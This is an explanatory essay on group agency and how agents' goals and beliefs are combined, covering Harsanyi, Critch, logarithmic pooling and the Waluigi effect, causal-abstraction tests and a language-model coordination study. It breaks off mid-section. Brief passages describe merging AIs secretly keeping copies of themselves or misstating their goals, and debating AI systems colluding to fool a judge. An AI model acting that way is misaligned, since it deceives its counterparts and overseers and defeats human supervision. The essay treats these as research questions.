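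An individualist can say that the chairperson's announcement and each worker's habit of going along with it may be enough to explain the same events. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes Kirk Ludwig's view that each member has an ordinary conditional intention, such as "I will support this if the majority votes for it". On this view, the procedure is something people follow, not part of a further mind.

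This description seems correct, but the other one is still useful. Someone who sells safety guards can predict the company's order from its record that the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. With three workers, 64 patterns of votes would produce that record, and the seller doesn't need to know which one occurred. By the test of the intentional stance, being able to predict the order this way is a reason to treat the company as an agent, even though individuals still carry out everything it does.

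Flanagan (2018) offers a more specific objection. We can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing what led to the intention. A group can't testify about itself in this way, so Flanagan argues that we can identify its intention only through whatever determines it, such as its members' votes. An authorised spokesperson doesn't fully solve this problem, because we have to know who gave the authority. But an agent's behaviour is also evidence of what it intends. The seller could infer the company's intention from its past orders, much as people learn what an animal wants by watching it.

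### How later judges treat split decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests whether specialists treat a group as having judgments that its majority rejects. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of nine US Supreme Court justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. bring certain cases in federal court. Three relied on one argument and two on another, and neither argument had a majority. According to the paper, if later judges saw the court as a single rational agent, they should give its underlying arguments as much authority as the conclusion that five justices supported.

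The study found 16 decisions of this type and had enough data for 14. The AI model GPT-5 classified later references to each point as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding ties, the majority's point was received more favourably than the leading minority argument in 9 of 12 cases, and than the rival minority argument in 11 of 13. If there were no difference, results at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time for the first comparison and 1 per cent for the second. The majority's point did better than both arguments in only 7 of the 14 cases.

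The study concludes that later judges follow the votes of individual justices and don't credit the court with a mind of its own. But the sample is small, and there is another explanation. Rich and Knowlton describe an American rule under which a split decision sets a precedent only on the points that a majority of the justices agreed on, provided those justices also supported the outcome. Later judges may prefer the majority's point because this rule requires it, whether or not they see the court as an agent.

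### Whether group agents let people escape blame

Whether a group is an agent also affects whom we should blame. Suppose three inspectors agree to reopen a bridge only if its piers are sound, its planks are strong and the river will stay low. Each inspector doubts a different point, so in separate votes every point passes two to one, and they reopen the bridge. If it collapses, each inspector can truthfully say that he would have kept it closed had the decision been his alone.

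Pettit and others infer that if we give each member only the blame he deserves, some blame may be left over for the group. French and Patricia Werhane each defended a strong form of this view, on which we sometimes can't pass a corporation's moral responsibility on to individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989) rejects their view, though he notes that it is politically attractive because critics of business could blame the company while its defenders insisted that the managers were innocent.

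The bridge case is unclear because blame depends on how the inspectors voted. If they sat in one room and heard the result, each could have objected before the first cart crossed, so each is to blame for staying silent. If they voted by post under an inherited rule, and none could see that the others also had doubts, there may be more blame that no individual inspector bears. Even then, someone may be to blame for keeping a dangerous rule.

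Critics worry that "the company did it" becomes an excuse, especially if shareholders pay the fine and the managers keep their jobs. Pettit gives members no such excuse, because he argues that each individual always decides whether to act for the group or refuse. He also thinks a group can answer for its conduct, because it can state its commitments and people can criticise it for breaking them, though he calls groups persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

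Blame can also extend beyond a group's members. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, argues that philosophers have neglected agents who act through others, such as a company that files for bankruptcy through a law firm. If a bakery sends out mouldy bread through a carter, the carter may be blameless because he never saw inside the sacks. The bakery is to blame if its rules left nobody to check the flour, and the baker is also to blame if she knew the flour was mouldy and used it anyway.

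## Combining different goals and beliefs into one policy

The judges in the discursive dilemma only had to answer yes or no, but the firm's manager often has to consider how much a decision matters to each founder and how likely each result is. If the miller and the baker want her to act for both of them, they need to agree on a *policy*, a plan for what the firm will do in each situation it might face.

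### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members agree on the probabilities. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility. Such a person gives every outcome a score, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Harsanyi also assumed that the group chooses in the same way, with scores of its own, and that it respects unanimity, so it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member does. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two members,

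*U = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>*,

where the weights stay fixed and neither is negative.

The proof starts with the case where each member's expected utility is the same under two options. Every member is then indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Now suppose a fair coin decides between two options. Each member's expected utility from the toss is the average of their expected utilities from the two options, and the same is true of the group. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant that affects no choice, preserves averages in this way, so the group's expected utility must have that form.

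The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the founders still have to bargain over them. Once they agree, the weights no longer depend on who owns what, unlike the weights in the sum that a competitive market maximises.

Suppose the firm can buy either new millstones or a new oven. The miller scores the millstones 1 and the oven 0, and the baker does the reverse. They could also toss a coin to decide.

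| | Miller | Baker | Group with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Group with equal weights | Miller's score times baker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstones | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oven | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Whatever the weights, the group's score for the toss is the average of its scores for the two purchases, so it can't be higher than both. A group with equal weights is indifferent among all three options, so it has no reason to toss the coin, even if both founders think a toss is the only fair way to decide. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

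The assumption responsible for this is the *independence axiom*. If someone likes B at least as much as A, the axiom requires them to like a gamble between B and C at least as much as a gamble between A and C, when the chance of getting C is the same in both. Let A and C both be the millstones, B the oven, and the chance of C one half. If the firm is indifferent between the millstones and the oven, it must also be indifferent between getting the millstones for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of the two it gets.

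Garrabrant rejects this axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (VNM refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility). He wants rational agents to be able to prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, partly so that they can stick to fair procedures they agreed on earlier. The rule in the last column of the table has this property. A group that multiplies its members' expected utilities, as in John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, strictly prefers the toss.

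According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection to the independence axiom is that it conflicts with some individual preferences that seem rational. For example, many people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones, even when the prize is the same.

A defender of the axiom can reply that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Suppose the group scores "millstones after heads" and "oven after tails" as 1, and the opposite combinations as 0. The toss then scores 1 and either purchase without it scores 0.5, so the group can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility. But if people may redefine outcomes this freely, the axiom rules out very little. Under either approach, the group must also remember that it has already tossed the coin. If the coin lands on heads and the manager then applies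 the multiplying rule without taking the toss into account, she will want to toss it again.

### Merging by adopting one utility function

Two AI systems might use Harsanyi's sum to merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared them with two corporations that want to cooperate. Merging saves corporations some of the costs of trading that Coase described, but the merged company then has to keep its managers and staff working in the owners' interests.

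Dai thought AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and property. The new AI would replace them, so nobody would have to supervise them afterwards. They would only have to verify, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed function. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

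Two merging AIs would also each need evidence that the other had handed over everything and shut down, since an AI could cheat by secretly keeping a copy of itself or some of its property. Each would need to know the other's original goals too, because an AI could exaggerate how much it cares about a disputed resource, or even change its goals before the merger to get a better deal.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* likewise expects AIs to coordinate more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply long lists of numbers, and its goals, if it has any,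 are somewhere in those numbers.

Two months after his first message, Dai described a different problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. They can't both succeed, but both will fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half each. If they merge, the new AI will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

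As with the millstones and the oven, both AIs might accept a coin toss, but a successor that maximises the weighted sum can't strictly prefer the toss. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational by the usual definition. The AIs could instead toss the coin first and then build a successor with the winner's goal, which would be rational by that definition. But the loser would have to help build an AI that does nothing for its own goal.

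### When the members expect different things

Harsanyi assumes that a group's members agree on probabilities. If they don't, the group might average their beliefs as well as their utilities, but this can go wrong, as in another of Dai's examples. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying to open it costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Alone, each would try, since the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45. It would leave the safe alone because an attempt would be worth only 1.35, so the two AIs would refuse to merge.

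A merged policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another, with each member judging by their own beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the computer scientist Andrew Critch proved that such a policy uses each member's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that member. It also multiplies the weight it gives each member by the probability that the member had assigned to what the group has since observed.

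Suppose the miller gives rain at the summer fair a probability of 0.8, while the baker gives it 0.2. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. If it rains, the miller's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the baker's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.8 and 0.2. If they make the same forecasts for the autumn fair and it rains again, the miller's weight rises to about 0.94. If the autumn fair is dry, both weights return to 0.5.

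Being right about the weather thus gives the miller more influence over the firm's goals. To see why efficiency requires this, suppose the founders must decide in advance how to spend the firm's surplus. Each scores 20 if half of it goes to their own side of the business, and 30 if all of it does. With fixed equal weights, the manager splits the surplus whatever the weather, and each founder gets 20. With shifting weights, she gives everything to the mill if it rains, because the miller's weight is then 0.8, and 0.8 × 30 = 24 is more than the 20 that an even split would score. If it stays dry, she gives everything to the bakery. Before the fair, each founder is 80% confident of winning and values this policy at 0.8 × 30 = 24, so both prefer it to an even split.

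In effect, the policy settles a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a robot divides a cake between two people who disagree about its colour. Each is 90 per cent sure of being right, so each gets an expected utility of 27 from the bet. Critch and Russell prove that no policy with fixed weights can give both people that much.

The general proof treats the group as one agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one, the miller's beliefs are true and only his utility counts; in the other, the same holds for the baker. The starting weights act as the probabilities of the two worlds, and the agent updates them on evidence in the usual way. Critch calls this link between beliefs and goals a fiction, since an accurate weather forecast is no evidence that the mill deserves the money. When members share the same beliefs, every observation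 multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The founders can't both be right about the rain. An outsider who gives rain a probability of one half would value the bet at 15 for each founder, less than an even split. Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the members favour the same policy for incompatible reasons. Critch's theorem assumes that the founders know each other's forecasts and still disagree. In practice, the baker might ask why the miller is so sure of rain, and change her mind after hearing the answer.

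### Whether the loser would keep the deal

If it rains, the baker gets nothing from the surplus. She agreed to this when she expected a dry day, but once it rains, she would do better by demanding half. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave to later work the case where the parties keep some control over the system they built.

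This problem gets worse as the weights shift, because a party who keeps forecasting badly ends up with almost no influence. Pareto optimality doesn't prevent this, since a policy that serves only the miller is also Pareto optimal. Critch therefore points out that a bargain must also give each party at least what they could get without it.

The founders could make the bet smaller. Suppose either founder could always leave the firm and do as well as if their side received a quarter of the surplus, which they would score at 10. Each would score three-quarters at 25. If the winner's side receives three-quarters and the loser's side a quarter, each founder expects 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22. That is less than the 24 of the full bet but more than the 20 of an even split, and the loser has no reason to leave. How far a group can use Critch's rule depends on its control structure. The full bet works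 if the manager can enforce it or the founders can't leave, as when two AIs shut down after building a successor. Otherwise the members have to limit what anyone can lose.

### Pooling agents as probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo ask when every member gains by joining a group. They represent an agent as a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. As in active inference, an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about, so the list expresses its goals as well as its beliefs.

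If member *i* gives an outcome the probability *P<sub>i</sub>*, its welfare from that outcome is log *P<sub>i</sub>*. The logarithm comes from the training of language models, which rewards a model for giving a high log-probability to the text that comes next. A member gains from joining if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities than when they follow its own.

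A *linear pool* takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to one:

*P = P<sub>1</sub><sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × P<sub>2</sub><sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> / Z*,

where *β<sub>1</sub>* and *β<sub>2</sub>* are the weights and *Z* does the rescaling. This is Harsanyi's sum in another form, because adding weighted logarithms amounts to multiplying powers. It also gives members a veto. If either of them gives an outcome zero probability, so does the group.

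If we apply the paper's construction for three outcomes to what the bakery makes on Saturdays, with equal weights, we get the following numbers.

| | Miller | Baker | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Cakes | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Pies | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Each founder's average welfare | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.204 | −0.561 |

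Both founders gain under the logarithmic pool. They share a favourite, and each strongly dislikes the other's second choice, so multiplying their probabilities nearly eliminates both second choices, cakes and pies. The linear pool keeps both, and the miller loses far more from getting pies one Saturday in twenty than he gains elsewhere.

Linear pooling can never make every member better off. It is equivalent to picking a member at random and doing what that member would have done. Unless the members are identical, the average spreads probability more widely than they do. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that the weighted average of the members' gains is then negative, so at least one member must lose.

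With only two outcomes, even the logarithmic pool fails to help both members. Suppose the bakery can make only bread or cakes, and the miller gives bread a lower probability than the baker does. The pooled probability lies between theirs, so the miller gets more bread than under his own probabilities, which helps him only if he gives bread a probability above one half. The baker gets less bread, which helps her only if she gives it a probability below one half. Both conditions can't hold, because her probability is higher than his.

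A third outcome makes mutual gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights benefits them all. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, the miller may be better off in the firm even if the part of him that wants to sleep late is not.

These gains need careful interpretation. By this measure, the miller would do even better if the bakery made bread every Saturday, which he could have chosen without a partner. If he plans cakes one week in ten because he likes variety, the measure counts losing that variety as an improvement.

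### What pooling implies for language models

In its last step, a language model usually scores each possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities. If several parts of the model contribute to the score, adding their contributions amounts to logarithmic pooling. Lee, Kondor and Ngo use this to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after Waluigi, the rival of the friendly Nintendo character Luigi.

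Suppose developers give more weight to a helpful "Luigi" component but need the model's overall behaviour to stay close to what it was. Other components must then offset most of the change. The paper proves that, if the components similar to Luigi keep their weight, a component opposed to Luigi (a "Waluigi") must gain some. A second theorem shows that, under the same limit on how far the model's behaviour may change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of harmful outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone does.

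These results are about a mathematical model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present them as a baseline for reasoning and don't claim to have found such personas inside a trained system. They also prove that almost any list of probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents, so we can't tell from the mathematics which of them, if any, a language model contains. The theorems use approximations that hold only for small changes. The first theorem also depends on the limit on overall change, since developers who accept a large change in behaviour can strengthen Luigi without strengthening its opposite.

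### Coalitions that keep their members

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives a broader theory of agents as lasting coalitions. He treats each of an agent's goals as a subagent that protects its own interests and bargains with the others, and with a general drive to make the agent's goals more systematic. A simple goal that gained influence early may keep it after other goals have become more sophisticated, much as childhood wishes still affect what adults do. His larger example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

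Nothing outside such an agent forces its later versions to keep the bargains that earlier ones made. Ngo suggests that self-trust might lead them to do so, because someone who breaks their past self's promises has less reason to expect their future self to keep the promises they make now. He treats this as an open question.

Ngo thinks the members of a coalition should agree on procedures instead of on one utility function, because they can't foresee every decision. He prefers procedures that work even if members would lie about what they want. For example, if the miller divides the surplus in two and the baker picks a part, neither needs to know how much the other values each part. For more complex agents, Ngo has proposed prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle values.

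Critics reply that a good merger must lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of Pareto-optimal policies, because otherwise another merger would be better for some members and worse for none. Every policy on the frontier maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, though a coin toss may be needed to choose between tied policies. Weighted sums are also less rigid than the millstone example suggests. When the founders can divide the surplus and each values the second half less than the first, equal weights produce an even split.

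Ngo answers with the example of a marriage. If one partner made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes, the couple would never act inconsistently, but the other partner couldn't ensure that this continued. Most couples accept some inconsistency so that each keeps some power, and democracies accept inefficiency for the same reason. The frontier in the critics' argument includes policies that the members can't enforce. The critics' argument is strongest for AIs that can verify a successor before giving up control, while Ngo's is stronger for people and for AIs that can't read one another's goals.

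A coalition might also collapse into rule by one member. Its members could draw lots for a leader, whose utility function would then become the group's. Ngo objects that this is wasteful, because a leader chosen by lot would spend the whole surplus on one side of the business, so each founder could expect only 15 instead of 20. He accepts that coalitions can fall to a single ruler, as some countries do, but thinks that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake dictatorships.

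*The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* questions the argument that a powerful mind needs a coalition that keeps admitting new subagents, with goals of their own, because they bring new understanding. If the newcomers are capable agents, the existing subagents could acquire the same understanding themselves and needn't share power. If the newcomers aren't agents, they can't bargain or keep agreements. The essay accepts that human societies work as such coalitions, but attributes this to the fixed size of the human skull. One person can understand only so much, so new ideas keep requiring new people. A miller needs a baker partly because he can't learn her trade and still run the mill. A program that could copy her skills would have less reason to keep bargaining with her.

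## Tests for whether a group acts as one agent

The miller and the baker may agree on a formula for dividing the surplus and then each do as they please, so an observer needs a way to tell from their behaviour whether they act as one agent. An observer who takes the intentional stance can test this only informally, by describing the pair as one agent and seeing how well that description predicts what they do. Some researchers have tried to turn this test into a calculation.

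### Two players of matching pennies

A commenter on Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* proposed a model that they called extremely simplistic. In it, a choice shows an intention if some combination of beliefs and wishes would make that choice strictly better than every alternative.

Suppose the miller and the baker play matching pennies. Each can show heads, show tails or toss the penny. The miller wins if the two pennies match, and the baker wins if they differ. Both decide to toss.

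The miller's toss can be intentional if he believes that the baker can foresee any face he chooses and will show the opposite. Choosing either face would then lose, while a toss would win half the time, so the toss is strictly best. The baker's toss makes sense for the same reason if she believes that the miller would copy any face she chose.

We can treat the pair as one player who controls both pennies and gives each of the four possible results a score. Two tosses produce each result a quarter of the time, so their expected score is the average of the four. That average can't be higher than the best score, and the pair could get the best result for certain by placing the coins. No set of scores makes two tosses strictly best, so the pair has no intention, although each player has one. For the same reason, a firm with fixed weights couldn't strictly prefer a coin toss to both the millstones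 and the oven.

If both players choose to show heads, the pair has an intention in this model, because someone who wanted two heads would do exactly that. By the same reasoning, two strangers in different towns who each happen to put a penny down heads up also have an intention as a pair. An observer can invent a wish for exactly the result that any definite pair of actions produces, as Dennett did for his lectern. To rule out such cases, the observer also needs to know what the pair would have done in different circumstances.

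### Agents in a causal model

Jørgensen and colleagues include other circumstances in their definition of an agent. They start from a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. At the bakery, the weather affects how many customers come, which, together with how much the baker decides to bake, determines the sales.

Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the baking is the baker's policy, such as "sixty loaves if the sky is clear at five, forty otherwise". The mechanism for the customers might be that half of them stay at home when it rains. A change in one mechanism can change another. If the customers all bought umbrellas and came even in the rain, the baker would change her policy.

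On this definition, an agent is a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function. Whatever the other mechanisms are, its policy must be one that a rational pursuer of that utility might choose. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean *best response*, the policy with the highest expected utility given everything else.

This definition would still count Dennett's lectern as an agent, as long as the lectern was indifferent to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy changes when some other mechanism changes. An oven thermostat that turns up the heat below 200 degrees doesn't qualify. It reacts to the temperature, but it would keep the same rule if the bakery switched to a dough that burns at 180. The baker qualifies because she would reset the thermostat for the new dough.

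### When one agent can stand in for several

A detailed model of the firm might include everyone who works there, while a simple one contains only "the firm" and its wheat order. Causal abstraction is a way to check whether the simple model is faithful to the detailed one. The check uses *interventions*, which are changes that someone imposes on a mechanism from outside, such as a new tax on wheat.

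An analyst can work out the effect of the tax by imposing it in the detailed model, calculating what each person does, and adding up the wheat they order. The analyst can also translate the tax into the simple model and calculate what a single agent would order. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same probabilities when nobody intervenes and under every intervention that has a translation. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to a mechanism in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one. A group acts as one agent if its joint action belongs to a single agent in some abstraction.

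By this standard, even members with identical aims may not form one agent. Suppose the miller and the baker have the same utility, which depends on whether the mill's stones suit the bakery's oven.

| | Old oven | New oven |
|---|---|---|
| **Old stones** | 1 | 0 |
| **New stones** | 0 | 2 |

A single agent that controlled both the stones and the oven would always choose the new stones and the new oven. Two people who each control one can get stuck with the old ones, because the score would fall from 1 to 0 if either changed alone. There are therefore two stable outcomes when each person plays a best response to the other, but the one-agent model predicts only one of them, so it isn't an abstraction of the pair.

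Jørgensen and colleagues show that the answer changes if the members reason differently. If each member assumes when choosing that the other will adapt, which they call *first mover* rationality, both switch to the new equipment and the pair counts as one agent. A manager who can order both changes at once would have the same effect. A pair with common aims therefore also needs either a control structure or a suitable way of reasoning about each other to act as one agent.

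### A whole that seeks what neither part seeks

Conversely, a whole can pursue an aim that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of the *actor-critic* algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. One part, the actor, tries to choose the actions that the other part, the critic, will score highest. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims to maximise the reward itself, but the algorithm as a whole does.

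Suppose the bakery uses such a program to decide each morning whether to put a tray of warm rolls in the window. The program gets a reward of 1 if the bread sells out by noon. A queue forms with probability 0.7 if the tray is in the window and 0.2 if it isn't. The bread sells out with probability 0.9 if a queue forms and 0.3 if it doesn't.

An accurate critic scores the tray at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 and an empty window at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The actor picks the option with the higher score, so it puts out the tray.

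Now the town council sends an officer to break up queues, so the bread sells out only one time in ten when a queue forms. Once the critic has adjusted, the tray scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16 and the empty window scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26, so the actor leaves the window empty.

A single agent that wanted only to sell out would have made the same choice on both occasions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of such probabilities when the program makes one decision at a time. The model with one reward-seeking agent is therefore a strong abstraction of the actor and the critic.

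This resolves a puzzle about incentives. By a standard test on the detailed diagram, neither part has an incentive to influence the state of the world, here the queue. The actor's objective is a score, and the critic's is accuracy. Yet the program creates queues whenever they help sales, and an engineer who checked each part separately for unwanted incentives would miss the incentive to do so. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested drawing the two parts as a single agent, but gave no argument for it.

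The proof assumes that the critic already predicts accurately, so it doesn't cover a program that is still learning. The simple model also omits the critic, so it can't represent tampering with it. If a prankster made the critic overrate the tray, the actor would put it out even when it hurt sales, and an observer who expected the program to seek reward would be wrong.

### Ruling out an agent at the higher level

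Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if every member follows a fixed rule that no change elsewhere would alter, their joint action can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps all the information the members act on. For example, a hundred thermostats with fixed settings don't form an agent, however complicated the temperatures in the building become.

The condition about keeping information matters because a crude summary can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a clerk orders wheat after every red letter and never after a blue one, but the simple model records only whether a letter arrived. If farmers start sending more red letters, the clerk will seem to have become more willing to order after a letter, though the rule hasn't changed.

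Such a theorem could be useful for supervising AI systems. In one proposal, two systems debate a question so that each exposes the other's mistakes to a judge. The method fails if the debaters collude and in effect form one agent with an aim other than the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest ruling this out mathematically. But their current theorem covers only members whose policies never respond to anything, and debaters trained against each other probably don't meet that condition. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the theorem as a first step towards a theory of when composite agents emerge.

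### Five countries that vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world's. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person.

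The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one player, whose utility has the same form but its own values of *A*, *B* and *D*. This player would choose *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The interventions reduce *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. For each intervention, the detailed model finds an equilibrium, in which no citizen would gain by voting differently. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 new interventions and compared its error with a constant forecast's. The errors in the table are averages, summed over the five countries.

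| Voting rule | Error when forecasting no change | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | down 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | up 9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, and payments make honesty their best option. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility. Adding functions of this form gives another function of the same form, so each country acts exactly as one agent whose utility is a version of Harsanyi's sum. The small remaining error arises because the network learned imperfectly. This result confirms that the method works, but the test could not have shown that the countries weren't single agents.

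The median rule is a better test. It sets pollution at a level that half the voters would like to raise and half would like to lower. A country using this rule need not behave as if it had one utility function, but the simulated countries nearly did. This is probably because small changes in many people's preferences move the median only slightly, so the country behaves like one person with steady tastes.

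Under the random dictator rule, a random draw picks one citizen in each country to decide. After each draw, the country acts like a perfect agent because one person controls it. The next draw may pick someone with quite different tastes, so the country has a control structure but no lasting aims. The network's inputs included how preferences had changed but not who would be in charge, and its predictions were worse than a forecast of the average outcome. An observer who knew who the dictators were could have predicted the pollution accurately.

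Jørgensen and colleagues say they chose simplicity over realism. All their citizens have utilities of the same form. They also assume that interventions change a country's *A*/*B* but not its *D*/*B*, an assumption that is certain to hold only under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The forecast of no change is also easy to beat. A network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences might have done as well without treating countries as agents. The simulation therefore shows that the one-agent description can be accurate, but it doesn't show that the description is indispensable, as List's argument for group agents requires.

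### Information that only the whole carries

Testing for an abstraction requires a model of the members and a guess about the group's utility. An analyst who has only a record of the members' actions can instead test whether the members together carry information that none of them carries alone. Riedl (2025) applied this idea to groups of AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

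A staircase lamp with a switch at each end illustrates such information. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both can tell. The two switches together therefore provide one bit of information about the lamp, all of it *synergy*.

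*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources tell us about a target into four amounts:

total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source. The table gives a pure case of each type, where the answer to every question is equally likely to be yes or no.

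| Question | Sources | Each source alone | Both together | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | The two switches | 0 and 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |
| Is there a wedding today? | Two copies of the order book | 1 and 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Is the mill grinding? | The mill wheel and a tossed coin | 1 and 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |

### A guessing game for language models

Riedl used a game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had developed for people. Each member of a group proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The members can't see one another's guesses or communicate, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

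Players who all follow the same sensible strategy usually fail. For example, three players with a target of 40 might each always guess the middle of the range that still seems possible.

| Round | Each player's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | Too low |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | Too high |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | Too high |
| 5 | 13 | 39 | Too low |
| 6 | 14 | 42 | Too high |

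To reach 40, one player has to guess 14 while the other two guess 13, but the players aren't told who should guess 14. Human groups reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

In a preliminary study, Riedl ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Making the model's answers more random raised the odds, perhaps because it stops identical agents from making identical guesses.

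The main experiment tested three prompts, each on 200 groups of ten agents. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who loves classical music. The last prompt kept the personas and also told agents to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this a "theory of mind" prompt, after the psychologists' term for the ability to reason about other minds.

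Riedl tested for synergy in several ways. The *pair test* measures the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. The *group-error test* measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it individually. A positive score means the group's current error is a better predictor than the agents' individual contributions added together. Riedl also measured how much information sets of three agents provide about the group's next error.

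### Shuffling the records

Short records make such measures misleading, because even random numbers seem to predict one another when there are few of them. Riedl therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled records.

One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. If Ann always guesses high and Bob always guesses low, this destroys the pattern without changing any round's total. If the score falls after this shuffle, it depended on agents keeping steady roles. The other shuffle moves guesses to different rounds, which breaks the link between what the agents do in one round and what they do in the next. If the score falls after this one, it depended on agents adapting to one another over time.

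Riedl also compared the groups with simulated players that mechanically guess the midpoint, like those in the table. Their guesses rise and fall together because they get the same feedback, so these players can look coordinated without adapting to one another.

### What the prompts changed

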